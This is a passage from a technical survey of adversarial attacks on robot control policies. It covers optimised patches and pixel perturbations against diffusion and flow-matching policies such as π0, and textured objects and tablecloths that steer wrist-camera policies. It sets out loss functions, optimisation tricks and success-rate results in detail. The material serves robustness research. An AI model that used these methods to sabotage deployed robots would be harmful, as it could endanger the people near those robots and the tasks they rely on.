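| No attack, or random noise | | 100% | 100% |
| Whole chain | about 70 s | 100% | 52% |
| Whole chain, eight-step sampler | about 6 s | 90% | 24% |
| Single step | 1.3–1.8 s | 62% | 2% |

Using the single-step loss was about 40 to 50 times faster than differentiating through the full denoising chain, and it did far more damage. Chen and colleagues suspect that randomness in sampling weakens the chain loss. Having many valid action chunks may also weaken it, since the targeted loss did much better than the untargeted one for both versions of the chain.

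On PushT, the task with the T-shaped block, all three targeted attacks cut the average score from 0.75 to 0.11, so the single-step loss was faster but not stronger. The evidence that it is also stronger comes from one other task.

Speed matters most to an attacker who changes the camera stream while the robot works. Even 1.3 seconds is longer than the 0.8 seconds between plans on Chi and colleagues' real robot. Someone who prints a patch computes it beforehand, so the time needed to run the long denoising chain was never much of a defence against physical attacks.

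### Patches against diffusion policies

Chen and colleagues computed each patch with the usual optimisation loop and the single-step loss. During optimisation, they shifted the patch by up to 40% of the image, rotated it by up to 45 degrees and sheared it by up to 50 degrees. The method allows random scaling, but the published settings fix the scale at 1, so the patch never appeared at other sizes. They optimised it for the side camera only. In the simulated test, the patch was on a box 6 centimetres square, and the other cameras could also see the patch.

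The table gives success rates for all eight policies, over 50 rollouts each.

| Task | CNN: no patch | CNN: noise patch | CNN: optimised patch | Transformer: no patch | Transformer: noise patch | Transformer: optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| Can | 98% | 90% | 16% | 92% | 94% | 44% |
| Square | 94% | 80% | 72% | 92% | 54% | 34% |
| Tool Hang | 80% | 56% | 48% | 86% | 12% | 2% |

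On average, the eight policies succeeded in 93% of rollouts without a patch, 72% with a noise patch and 50% with an optimised one, so about half of the drop came from merely having an unfamiliar square on the table. Optimising the patch clearly mattered on Can. On Lift and Tool Hang, and on Square with the CNN, it lowered success by at most ten points more than noise did, a difference that 50 rollouts can't reliably distinguish from chance.

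Denoising gave these policies no consistent protection. The patch had no effect on the CNN policy for Lift, but lifting a block leaves a wide margin for error, whereas Tool Hang needs precise alignment.

### Evidence that the image encoder is the weak part

Attacks on diffusion image generators were found to work mainly by distorting the encoder's output, and Chen and colleagues suspected the same of attacks on diffusion policies. They encoded 1,000 training images clean, with random noise and with the attack, and measured how far the encodings moved. They did this for two CNN policies, one for the Can task, where the whole-image attack cut the success rate to zero, and one for Lift, where the same attack left it at 100%. The encodings moved much further in the Can policy.

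This correlation covers only two policies and comes from whole-image perturbations, not patches. But it fits the policy's structure, because further denoising cannot correct a wrong encoding. Xu and colleagues' patch attack on the encoder is stronger evidence, since it also harmed π0.

The encoder can't be the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues added one fixed perturbation to every image of the Square task, the transformer policy's success rate fell to 4%, while the CNN policy's fell only to 62%. Both policies encode the images first, but they use different denoising networks after that. Either the denoising network affects how much a distorted encoding harms the policy, or training it together with the encoder changes what the encoder learns.

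### Five kinds of behaviour cloning under the same attack

Testing whether denoising itself helps requires a comparison with policies that do not denoise, trained on the same tasks. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, 2025) attacked five behaviour-cloning algorithms on three robomimic tasks. For each policy they computed one fixed perturbation, which changed every pixel by at most 6.25% of its range, and added it to every image from both cameras. They chose the perturbation to maximise the policy's training loss, which for the diffusion policy is the single-step loss above. The table gives success rates without and with the attack, averaged over three random seeds with 50 rollouts each.

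| Algorithm | How it produces an action | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | Outputs one action directly | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | Uses a network with memory to output several weighted Gaussian distributions | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | Scores sampled actions and picks the best | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
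| Diffusion policy | Denoises a chunk | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BeT | Picks discrete codes that a decoder turns into a chunk | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

The diffusion policy held up better under attack than the two simpler methods on Lift, but not on the harder tasks. Even on Lift, its 47% success rate under attack is a rough figure, because the standard deviation across the three seeds was 34 percentage points.

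Kalra and colleagues conjecture that the randomness in how implicit behaviour cloning and diffusion policies choose actions makes them more robust. Their results only weakly support this. VQ-BeT does not denoise, yet it did almost as well as the diffusion policy on Lift. Implicit behaviour cloning lost the least performance under attack, but it could barely do Can or Square without an attack, so it had little performance to lose. Kalra and colleagues also describe an effect that makes diffusion policies less robust. A fixed perturbation enters every denoising step in the same way, so the errors push the action chunk consistently to one side.

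They then applied each perturbation to policies it was not made for. The next table gives the diffusion policy's success rate when the perturbation came from another algorithm or from a separately trained diffusion policy. Each rate is based on 90 rollouts, except in the last row, where it is based on 60.

| Perturbation made on | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 100% | 99% | 96% |
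| Plain behaviour cloning | 100% | 31% | 93% |
| LSTM-GMM | 100% | 61% | 89% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 99% | 88% | 90% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% | 50% | 87% |
| Another diffusion policy | 97% | 0% | 12% |

On Lift and Square, perturbations made against policies trained with other algorithms barely affected the diffusion policy. On Can, a perturbation made against plain behaviour cloning, which has no denoising chain to differentiate through, cut the diffusion policy's success rate from 99% to 31%. Perturbations made against another diffusion policy worked on both of the harder tasks.

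In the opposite direction, perturbations made on diffusion policies did more damage to the other algorithms than perturbations transferred among those algorithms. On the Can task, they cut success rates from 72% under random noise to 1% for plain behaviour cloning, from 83% to 11% for LSTM-GMM, and from 93% to 50% for VQ-BeT. On Square, the same three fell from 64% to 4%, from 41% to 0% and from 68% to 22%. On Lift, only LSTM-GMM fell much, from 41% to 16%, and random noise had already done most of the harm there.

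All five algorithms use the same type of image encoder, although each policy trains its own. If the encoders learn similar features, that could explain why perturbations transfer between policies that produce actions in such different ways. Kalra and colleagues leave this open, since the policies also share tasks and demonstrations.

### Do flow-matching models resist attack?

The claim that flow-matching models are robust comes largely from one benchmark. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) exposed several VLA models to 17 disturbances on LIBERO, and π0 outperformed OpenVLA by 27.9 percentage points and π0-FAST by 5.1. The comparison with π0-FAST is more informative because π0-FAST uses the same vision-language model as π0 but predicts tokens instead of denoising, while OpenVLA differs from π0 in many other ways. So the gain that could be credited to denoising is about five points.

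None of the 17 disturbances is an optimised image, so the results measure how π0 copes with accidents rather than with attacks that optimise a pattern. The disturbances include noise on the robot's commands, blurred or rotated images, extra objects, changed lighting and reworded instructions. π0 succeeded in 96% of undisturbed rollouts, 93.1% with three irrelevant objects in the scene and 94.3% under changing light. Its success rate fell to 51.4% under strong pixel noise and to 20.8% when a tenth of the pixels were stuck at an extreme value.

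*DRIFT* set out to show that the robustness is largely an artefact of the attacks people had tried. It puts the loss on the velocity field, the network that a flow-matching policy follows from noise to action. At denoising step $k$, counted from 0 at the noise end, the attacker compares the velocity with and without the patch and maximises the squared difference:

$$L_k = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert v_\theta\big(A^{\tau_k}_{\text{patched}},\tau_k,O(x')\big) - v_\theta\big(A^{\tau_k}_{\text{clean}},\tau_k,O(x)\big)\Big\rVert^2,\qquad \tau_k = k/K$$

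At $k=0$ both chunks are still the same random noise, so the attacker doesn't need to roll out the denoising chain. The final attack uses only this first step of π0's ten.

The patch measured 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist camera's image, and sat at the bottom centre, over the gripper. The optimisation started from a grey square and took 500 steps on one consumer graphics card, using 696 wrist-camera frames from LIBERO's Spatial suite. The same patch was tested on all four suites, with 100 episodes per suite and three random seeds. Attacking the successor model, π0.5, required a patch of 64 × 64 pixels. The attack success rates in the table are the share of clean successes that the patch removed.

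| Attack on the wrist image | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA (loss on the finished chunk) | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA (loss on the image embedding, 64 × 64 pixels) | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| Loss on the first denoising step | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The random pattern had almost no effect, which agrees with Guo and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because π0 works well with an unfamiliar square over its gripper but fails almost every time when the square carries an adversarial pattern.

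The weak results for UADA and EDPA should be read with some caution. *DRIFT* uses an adapted version of UADA that differentiates through all ten denoising steps, so it resembles the chain loss that did poorly on Lift. Every attack ran for 500 optimisation steps, far fewer than Wang and colleagues or Xu and colleagues used for their own patches. UADA's results on π0.5 also varied with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 46 points on the Spatial suite, so it must have worked well in some runs. Longer optimisation might narrow the gap, but the comparison does show that the first-step loss finds a strong patch quickly.

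The patched robots failed in a uniform way. In five recorded episodes, the policy closed the gripper within the first seven control steps, long before the arm was near any object; without the patch, it closed around step 46. The arm still moved 40.6 centimetres on average, but its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres. The attack did not target this behaviour. Actions deviated from the clean ones by an average of 8.5% of the largest possible deviation, compared with 3.6% for the random pattern, so a small average error was enough to make the task fail.

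### Why the first step is enough

*DRIFT* optimised patches against each denoising step separately. Patches aimed at any one of steps 0 to 5 made nearly every task fail, while patches aimed at steps 6 to 9 caused almost no failures. The first step is therefore not uniquely vulnerable, but attacking it takes the least computation.

The way flow matching trains the network suggests a reason for this divide. A perfectly trained network outputs the average of $A-\epsilon$ over all the demonstrations that fit its input. At the first step the input chunk is pure noise and contains no information about the right action, so the velocity equals $\mathbb{E}[A\mid O]-\epsilon$. When the attacker subtracts the clean velocity from the patched one, the noise cancels:

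$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[A\mid O(x')] - \mathbb{E}[A\mid O(x)]\,\big\rVert^2$$

The random starting noise, which seemed to protect the policy, drops out, leaving only the change that the patch causes in the average action for that image. At a late denoising step, the chunk is nearly finished and already determines most of the action, so the network relies less on the image and a patch can change the output less. A real network behaves this way only approximately.

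An early error also has more steps in which to grow. Each denoising step moves the chunk along the velocity and passes the result to the next step, so an error in the first step changes the input to all later ones. In one experiment, *DRIFT* applied the patch at a single step and used the clean image for all the others. An error introduced at the first step shrank at first, then grew about threefold by the end. *FlowHijack* (2026) exploits the same growth with a backdoor, which the attacker creates by retraining the policy so that a trigger redirects its velocity field.

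Attacking several early steps was, unexpectedly, less effective than attacking only the first. Averaged over the four suites, attacking only the first step removed 99.8% of the clean successes, compared with 77.5% for the first three and 79.7% for the first five.

*DRIFT* attributes this to conflicting gradients. When the loss includes several steps, the patch moves along the sum of their gradients, which can point in different directions. The gradients for the first and last steps had a cosine of about −0.35, so a change to the patch that strengthens the attack on one step tends to weaken it on the other. At that angle, the sum of two gradients of equal length is only 57% as long as it would be if they pointed the same way. For all ten steps together, the figure was 45%.

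But for three steps the sum retained 94%, which seems too little cancellation to explain a loss of 22 points. The update also uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so the gradient's length doesn't matter directly. A better test is to remove the conflict and see whether the attack recovers. *DRIFT* did this with PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the others. The attack's success rate rose from 92% to 100% for three steps, from 77% to 100% for five, and from 14.9% to 30.9% for ten.

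So the conflict seems real, but its size at three steps is uncertain. This experiment starts from 92% where the main one found 77.5%, and the difference is not explained. The main result also varied by 28 points between seeds on the Goal suite. The poor result for ten steps probably has a second cause, because four of those ten are late steps that barely affect the task even when attacked alone.

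### Coupling all the steps

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, instead spread the loss over every denoising step. They attacked π0.5 with five denoising steps, slightly altering the whole camera image and recomputing the alteration each time the policy replanned. Their loss has two main parts. The first measures how far the attack moves the five actions the robot executes before taking its next image. The second adds up the velocity differences over all denoising steps. The second part has less weight until the first reaches a set size, so that it doesn't use up the small pixel budget too early.

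For comparison, the same attack was run without its second part, leaving only a loss on the executed actions. The table gives the fall in success rate on one LIBERO task, over eight or nine random seeds. Random noise at the largest budget did not lower the success rate.

| Largest change per pixel | Executed actions only | Executed actions and all velocities |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 98 points | 98 points |
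| 2/255 | 87 points | 91 points |
| 1/255 | 17 points | 38 points |

The velocity term helped the attack when the attacker had little room to change the image. It also moved the planned actions further at every budget, by 36% at 3/255 and 129% at 1/255. On two other tasks, the smallest budget caused almost no failures with either loss, and at 2/255 the velocity term raised the failure rate by 13 points on one task and 4 on the other. The significance tests cover the movement of the actions, not the failures.

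This is consistent with the result about the first step. Pan and colleagues never tried a loss on the first step alone, and they could adapt every pixel to each new image. The patch in *DRIFT* covered a fiftieth of the image and had to work on hundreds of frames, which makes it harder to find a compromise between conflicting steps.

Their control attack puts the loss on the executed actions and differentiates the whole chain. This approach did poorly against a diffusion policy, but at 3/255 it made nearly every rollout of the flow-matching policy fail. Flow matching uses few steps and adds no fresh noise between them, which probably makes the chain easier to differentiate. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) also sends gradients through the entire denoising chain, to make patches that steer diffusion policies instead of only disrupting them. How much a long chain hinders an attack therefore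 depends on the sampler and the number of steps.

Pan and colleagues worked in simulation, and their attack needs access to the camera stream during the task, so a physical attacker could not use it without modification.

### From pasted pixels to a sticker

*DRIFT* describes its patch as a sticker, 2 to 3 centimetres wide, that someone could put on the gripper. The evaluation instead pasted the pattern into the simulated wrist image before every query to the policy, always at the position used during optimisation. *DRIFT* reports no test with a printed patch or a real robot.

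Two further measurements suggest that a printed copy of the patch might be weaker. When *DRIFT* limited how far each pixel could move from its starting value, the attack success rate was at most 8.2% with a limit of 5% of the brightness range, and 97% with a limit of 10%. A printer or a dim room that flattens the pattern's contrast could therefore remove most of the attack's effect. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, also weakened the patch. At quality settings of 50 or below, the patch removed at most 12% of the clean successes on three of the four suites, and 16% to 21% on the Long suite. When the attacker allowed for the compression during optimisation, the attack success rate at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%.

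The attacker also needs the weights of the model under attack. A patch made on π0 removed only 0.4% of π0.5's clean successes at 32 pixels and 8.9% at 64 pixels. A 64-pixel patch made on π0.5 removed 24.7% of π0's. Both models share a weakness at the start of denoising, but the pattern that exploits it differs between them.

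## How does a camera that moves with the wrist change the attack?

A camera on the robot's hand changes its distance and angle to everything in the workspace as the arm moves. A patch on the table therefore grows, shrinks and tilts in the wrist image, and sometimes leaves it. The attacker has to find one pattern that works in all of these views, or keep the pattern in a view where it works.

### How large the pattern looks

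For a camera without lens distortion, a flat square patch with side $s$, at distance $d$, covers an image area of about

$$A \approx \left(\frac{f s}{d}\right)^2\cos\theta$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, and $\theta$ is the tilt, the angle between the camera's line of sight and the direction the patch faces. The area is inversely proportional to the square of the distance and proportional to the cosine of the tilt. The table applies the formula to a patch 10 cm square and a camera with a 60-degree field of view and a 224 × 224 image, for which $f$ is 194 pixels.

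| Distance | Tilt | Size in the image (pixels) | Area (pixels) | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | Face-on | 24 × 24 | 588 | 1.2% |
| 80 cm | 60° | 24 × 12 | 294 | 0.6% |
| 80 cm | 80° | 24 × 4 | 102 | 0.2% |
| 25 cm | Face-on | 78 × 78 | 6,021 | 12.0% |
| 25 cm | 60° | 78 × 39 | 3,011 | 6.0% |
| 25 cm | 80° | 78 × 13 | 1,046 | 2.1% |

Moving the camera from 80 cm to 25 cm away makes the patch's area in the image about ten times larger. Tilting the patch by 60 degrees halves that area, and tilting it by 80 degrees reduces it by 83%. The formula uses a single distance for the whole patch, which is slightly inaccurate at close range. At 25 cm and 80 degrees, the near edge is about 20 cm from the camera and the far edge about 30 cm, so the near edge looks 1.5 times as long as the far edge and the patch appears as a trapezoid. Its exact area is 8% larger than the formula gives.

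The patch's shape in the image matters as well as its area. Tilted by 80 degrees at 25 cm, the patch covers more pixels than it does face-on at 80 cm, but they form a strip 13 pixels high. π0 divides its images into tiles of 14 × 14 pixels, so the strip is about one tile high. Tilt also removes detail. If the pattern consists of 50 × 50 coloured cells, each image pixel averages about four cells when the patch is face-on at 80 cm. Tilting the patch by 80 degrees at that distance merges about 12 rows of cells into one row of pixels, which turns any fine detail the attacker optimised into a nearly uniform colour.

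The random transformations in a simple optimisation loop cover little of the range of views from a wrist camera. For example, Chen, Xue and Chen optimised their patches at a fixed scale, which left out the tenfold change in apparent area between 80 cm and 25 cm from the camera.

A fixed camera avoids most of these difficulties. Wang and colleagues physically tested the patch they had computed from the start of a rollout. They printed it at 18 × 18 cm and mounted it on a rigid support, roughly facing a fixed overhead camera. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. These conditions favoured the attack because the patch kept nearly the same size and shape in every image.

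### Drawing a pattern into a moving view

To optimise a pattern for a moving camera, the attacker needs images of it from many camera positions, and gradients that measure how each colour in the pattern affects each image. Ordinary robot simulators produce only the images. Differentiable renderers produce both, but rebuilding an entire robot scene in one would take a lot of work.

A common solution is to combine two renderers. The simulator draws the scene, including the robot and all the objects, and a differentiable renderer draws only the adversarial surface, from the same camera position. The attacker then pastes the surface into the simulator's image. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, used this method to optimise a patterned tablecloth. For camera $v$, they write the composite as

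$$\tilde I_v = M_v \odot R_v(T) + (1-M_v)\odot I_v$$

$I_v$ is the simulator's image, $R_v(T)$ is the differentiable rendering of the texture $T$, and the mask $M_v$ is 1 where the camera has a clear view of the surface. Only $R_v(T)$ depends on the texture, so the gradient passes through it and the attacker can treat the rest of the scene as a fixed picture.

The formula is almost the same as the one for pasting a patch at random, but here the camera's position determines where the pattern lands and how it is distorted. For a flat patch, the calculation is short. *One Patch, Many Policies* projects the four corners of a 25 cm square into each camera's image. The corners determine a homography, a mapping between two views of a plane, which gives the point on the patch that each image pixel shows. The pixel's colour is then a weighted average of the nearest patch colours. A depth test decides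 whether the pixel shows the patch at all:

$$M_v(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad z_{\text{patch},v}(x) \le z_{\text{scene},v}(x) + \delta$$

and 0 otherwise. The two $z$ values are the distances from the camera to the patch and to whatever the simulator has drawn at that pixel, and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. If the gripper is closer than the patch, the gripper stays in the picture. The optimisation changes only the colours, so the projection and the mask need no gradient.

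The differentiable renderer and the simulator produce different images, even of the same surface under the same lights. When Liu and colleagues drew an unpatterned cloth with the differentiable renderer instead of the simulator, the policy's internal features moved by 8.6% to 25.7%. This matters if the attacker's loss rewards distance from a clean image's features.

Suppose one feature has the value 10 when the simulator draws the plain cloth and 13 when the composite does. If the attacker measures squared distance from 10, the loss starts at 9 before the cloth has any pattern. Raising the feature by 1 adds 7 to the loss, while lowering it by 1 reduces it by 5. The optimisation will therefore push the feature up, whether or not that harms the policy more. If the attacker measures from 13 instead, either change adds 1 to the loss, so the difference between the renderers no longer favours either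 direction.

Liu and colleagues tested both references on π0.5, using cloths they had optimised on OpenVLA-OFT. Over four training runs, a clean reference drawn by the composite raised the average drop in success rate from 27.6 to 39.6 percentage points. The gain ranged from 1.5 to 18.5 points across runs. On OpenVLA-OFT itself, the choice of reference made no clear difference. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which puts textures on the objects a robot handles, instead addresses the mismatch by aligning the geometry and lighting of the two renderers.

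### A textured bottle and a reaching policy

Lee and colleagues designed their attack for wrist cameras. The policy they attack uses wrist images to move the gripper towards a can of tomato soup. They trained it by reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, and its image encoder is ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The attacker controls the texture of a mustard bottle in the same workspace.

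The two-renderer method builds each training image by drawing the bottle with the differentiable renderer and taking everything else from the simulator. The loss has two main parts. The pose loss acts on the policy's output and rewards movement towards the bottle. The saliency loss acts on a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image influences the output, and rewards shifting that influence from the can to the bottle.

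Lee and colleagues also control the order in which the optimisation samples camera distances. At first, most sampled positions are far from the bottle, where the camera can resolve only large areas of colour, so the optimisation produces a coarse pattern. As training goes on, the sampling shifts towards close views and the optimisation adds fine detail that is visible only at close range. They call this coarse-to-fine optimisation. They draw the distances from a beta distribution, whose peak can be moved from one end of a fixed interval to the other.

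### The flat patch compared with the bottle

To find out how much the object's 3D shape contributes to the attack, Lee and colleagues also optimised a flat pattern on the top face of a thin box. They used the same renderer, losses and schedule, so that only the shape differed. The table gives the share of 500 episodes in which the attack reached its goal. "Targeted" counts episodes in which the gripper went to the adversarial object, and "any failure" counts all episodes in which it didn't reach the can. The second column gives the share of its face-on area that a flat patch keeps, calculated from the cosine at the middle of each range.

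| Viewing angle | Flat patch's remaining area | Flat patch, targeted | Flat patch, any failure | Bottle, targeted | Bottle, any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 100% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| 10–20° | 97% | 61.4% | 74.4% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 20–30° | 91% | 54.8% | 66.8% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| 30–40° | 82% | 46.4% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| 40–50° | 71% | 31.0% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
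| 50–60° | 57% | 27.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 62.0% |
| 60–70° | 42% | 15.0% | 48.8% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 17% | 10.6% | 44.2% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The bottle and the patch are nearly equally effective when the camera sees the patch face-on, so the bottle's shape brings little advantage there. The gap widens as the viewing angle gets steeper, and at the steepest angles the bottle attracts the arm about three times as often as the patch.

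When the camera sees the patch at an angle, the targeted success rate falls faster than the patch's area in the image. At 40 to 50 degrees, the patch keeps 71% of its face-on area but only 42% of its face-on success rate, so the shrinking area can't be the only cause. Tilting also squeezes the pattern in only one direction, which distorts the shapes that the optimisation found. Lee and colleagues mention both effects but don't measure them separately.

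The bottle's targeted success also falls by more than half. When the camera views the bottle from a different direction, it sees a different part of the texture, with a different outline. One texture has to work in all of these views, so it is a compromise.

The angle affects the flat patch's ability to steer the arm more than its ability to disrupt reaches. Targeted success drops by 62 points between the best and worst angles, while the overall failure rate drops by 33. At the steepest angles, 44% of reaches still fail, although the patch rarely draws the arm to itself. Lee and colleagues' comparisons include no random-pattern control, so it is unclear from the table how many of these failures the optimised pattern caused.

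Other changes to the set-up weakened the attack but did not stop it. In a separate comparison, the bottle attracted the arm in 79% of episodes, while textures that Lee and colleagues optimised for dog-shaped and duck-shaped objects did so in 60% and 63%. When they used the texture optimised for a single wrist camera against a policy with a stereo pair of cameras, targeted success fell to 63%, but the overall failure rate barely changed, from 81% to 79%.

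### Distance, schedule and loss

Another experiment varied the robot's starting distance, again with 500 episodes per setting. The table shows targeted success for the nearest and farthest of five ranges and the average over all five. The last two columns show the average share of episodes that failed for any reason and the average error in the predicted movement.

| Version of the attack | Start at 25–36 cm | Start at 69–80 cm | Average targeted | Average, any failure | Movement error |
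|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, far views first | 61.6% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 81.8% | 0.45 |
| Without the saliency loss | 59.2% | 96.8% | 78.1% | 79.4% | 0.42 |
| Without the pose loss | 60.6% | 89.8% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 0.23 |
| All distances mixed | 56.0% | 94.6% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 0.31 |
| Near views first | 54.4% | 89.4% | 67.0% | 69.4% | 0.30 |
| Untargeted loss | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 15.2% | 0.04 |

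Sampling far views first was about seven points better than mixing all distances and 13 points better than sampling near views first. Lee and colleagues' pictures of the textures suggest that starting with near views produced fine detail that the later far views blurred, whereas starting with far views produced a coarse pattern that remained as the near views added detail.

The saliency loss added only about two points on average, but without the pose loss it still steered the arm to the bottle in 74% of episodes. That was only seven points below the full attack, although the movement error was about half as large (0.23 against 0.45). For this task, a modest error that always points towards the bottle is nearly as effective as a large one.

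The attack works best when the robot starts far away, even though the projection formula makes the bottle smallest in the image at that distance. It succeeds in 97.4% of episodes from the farthest starts and 61.6% from the nearest, so the bottle's apparent size at the start is a poor guide to how the rollout will end. A likely explanation is that a robot that starts far away has to make many more movements, and each one that goes slightly towards the bottle makes the bottle larger in the next image. A robot that starts close to the can may need only a few correct movements to finish. Lee and colleagues do not test this explanation.

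### Why the pattern has to stay in view

The last row of the table contains the most surprising result. With an untargeted loss, the bottle made only 15.2% of episodes fail. In this version, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{untargeted}} = -\lVert a - a_{\text{gt}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\frac{\sum (S\odot M_{\text{goal}})}{\sum M_{\text{goal}}}$$

Here $a$ is the policy's action on the image with the textured bottle, and $a_{\text{gt}}$ is its action on the normal image. $S$ is the saliency map, and $M_{\text{goal}}$ marks the pixels that show the can. The first term rewards large changes in the action. The second, with weight $\lambda$, rewards reducing the can's influence.

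An untargeted attack is usually easier than a targeted one, but a camera that moves with the wrist can interrupt it. Any image that shows the bottle can produce a wrong action, and a wrong action in an arbitrary direction often turns the camera away from the bottle. The policy then receives clean images again and continues to the can. Lee and colleagues describe the disruption as intermittent. This fits the movement error, which is averaged over a whole episode, including many images without the bottle, and was smallest, at 0.04, for the loss that rewards large errors.

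An object that stands to one side almost inevitably leaves the camera's view as the wrist approaches the target. A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers 46 cm to each side of its centre line at a distance of 80 cm, but only 14 cm at 25 cm. If the bottle stands 20 cm to the side of the can and the camera points at the can throughout, the bottle leaves the picture when the camera is about 35 cm away, and the policy makes the rest of the approach on clean images. Untargeted failures were most common, at 34.4%, when the robot started 69 to 80 cm away, where the bottle remains visible for the longest part of the reach.

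A targeted loss keeps the bottle in view by steering the camera towards it. Each movement towards the bottle makes it larger and more central in the next image, so the attacker keeps control of the input during the last part of the approach, when an object off to one side would have dropped out of view.

The attacker can also put the pattern where the arm has to go anyway. *One Patch, Many Policies* placed its 25 cm patch on the tabletop directly beneath an object that the task requires the robot to move, then tried the same patch at three tabletop positions unrelated to the task. The table gives success rates averaged over five policies, with 400 rollouts per policy and position.

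| Patch | Position | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 96% |
| Random pattern | Under the object | 81% |
| Optimised | Under the object | 38% |
| Optimised | Centre of the table | 72% |
| Optimised | Lower left of the table | 80% |
| Optimised | Lower right of the table | 85% |

The optimised patch did only slightly more harm in the centre of the table than noise did under the object, and in the two corners it did about as much harm as noise. A wrist camera approaching the object will have a patch beneath it in view, which may explain part of the difference between positions. Another possible reason is that the optimisation always placed the patch under an object, so the patch was not optimised for the other positions. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

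A third way to keep the pattern in view is to make it large. Liu and colleagues' tablecloth measures 60 × 40 cm and lies on the table, or on the floor in the LIBERO suite whose objects stand there. The wrist camera usually has some part of the cloth in view, but which part changes with every movement. Liu and colleagues therefore shifted, mirrored and rotated the pattern on the cloth at random during the optimisation, by any angle up to a half turn, so that any part of it would disturb the policy. Compared with a plain cloth, the pattern optimised without these changes lowered π0.5's average success rate by 12 points, and the pattern optimised with them lowered it by 44. Three random patterns with the same contrast and similar smoothness lowered it by an average of six points.

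### One pattern in two cameras

Most of the VLA policies in these experiments receive a wrist view and a fixed third-person view together, so one physical pattern appears in both at once, at different sizes and angles. Xu, Koh and colleagues pasted separate patches into each view, but Liu and colleagues' cloth has to work in both. Liu and colleagues also measured how much each view contributed.

One study ran π0.5 on 100 episodes of the LIBERO Object suite under four conditions. In each condition, either an adversarial cloth or a plain one was rendered into each camera's image. The cloth covered about 12% of the fixed camera's image and 34% of the wrist camera's image.

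| Adversarial cloth appears in | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither view | 98% |
| Fixed view only | 88% |
| Wrist view only | 75% |
| Both views | 34% |

The loss was 23 points with the pattern in the wrist view alone and 10 points with it in the fixed view alone. With the pattern in both views, the loss was 64 points, more than the 33-point sum of the separate losses. In 38 of the 98 episodes that succeeded with the plain cloth, the policy also succeeded with the pattern in either view alone but failed with it in both. A clean view may often give the policy enough information to make up for a corrupted one.

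Liu and colleagues attribute the larger effect in the wrist view to the combination of coverage and perspective. The cloth covered almost three times as much of the wrist image as of the other view, so the result does not prove that policies depend more on the wrist camera. On OpenVLA-OFT, where they optimised the pattern, they also compared the gradients from the two views and found them similar in size and almost perpendicular, with a median cosine between 0.005 and 0.054. A small change to the cloth that strengthens the attack in one view therefore hardly affects the other, and the optimisation can improve both without much conflict.

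A clean wrist view doesn't always protect the policy. *PASA-KV* (2026) attacked FastWAM, a world action model, which is a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will develop. The test robot was a six-joint arm with a head camera and a wrist camera. At every replanning step, software pasted a patch at a fixed place in the head view and left the wrist view unchanged. The strongest version of the attack reduced success to 0 out of 10 on each of three tasks. The digital patch avoided the problems of a pattern in the scene, and it was optimised on the same policy it attacked, whereas the cloth had to work on a policy it had not been optimised for. The two results are therefore compatible.

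### Limits of the bottle experiment

Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of viewpoint, but their robot only reaches for a target and does not grasp or place anything. In their real-robot trials, which found a somewhat weaker effect than the simulation, a reach counted as successful if the gripper came within 10 cm of the target. A 5 cm error would ruin most grasps but still count as a success here, so the results may understate how easily an attack disrupts a manipulation task. They may also overstate the attacker's control, because the test leaves out the final centimetres of a grasp, when a wrist camera sees little besides the target.

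The attacked policies are also much simpler than those in the previous sections. They all use small convolutional encoders and were trained by reinforcement learning, not from demonstrations. The experiments do not cover action chunks, denoising or a second, fixed camera. A flat patch loses its effect at steep angles largely because of geometry, so that finding should carry over to other policies, but the exact percentages may not.

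### A patch that travels with the camera

The gripper and the wrist camera move together, so a patch on the gripper keeps the same size, tilt and position in every wrist image. The attacker doesn't have to optimise for different viewpoints, and a small pattern can be enough, as with the sticker-sized patch that *DRIFT* pasted into a fixed place in the wrist image. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) uses the robot's hand or arm as one of two placements in its patch attacks on VLA models. Somebody has to touch the robot to attach such a patch, whereas a bottle or a cloth only has to be put in the workspace. With a fixed camera, a patch on the table stays in the same place in the image, while a patch on the gripper moves.

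If someone knocks the camera or mounts it differently, the patch appears elsewhere in the image, and an attack optimised for one position may fail. *WARP-VLA* (2026) tested π0.5 with the wrist camera mounted in positions it had not met in training, and the average success rate dropped to 39.2% without any attacker. A change of viewpoint can thus cause failures that look like the effect of an attack, so an experiment that varies the camera's position has to measure the clean policy from the same positions. Lee and colleagues do this for their bottle by counting only starting conditions that the clean policy can solve.

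## What do lighting, printing and the robot's own arm do to a patch?

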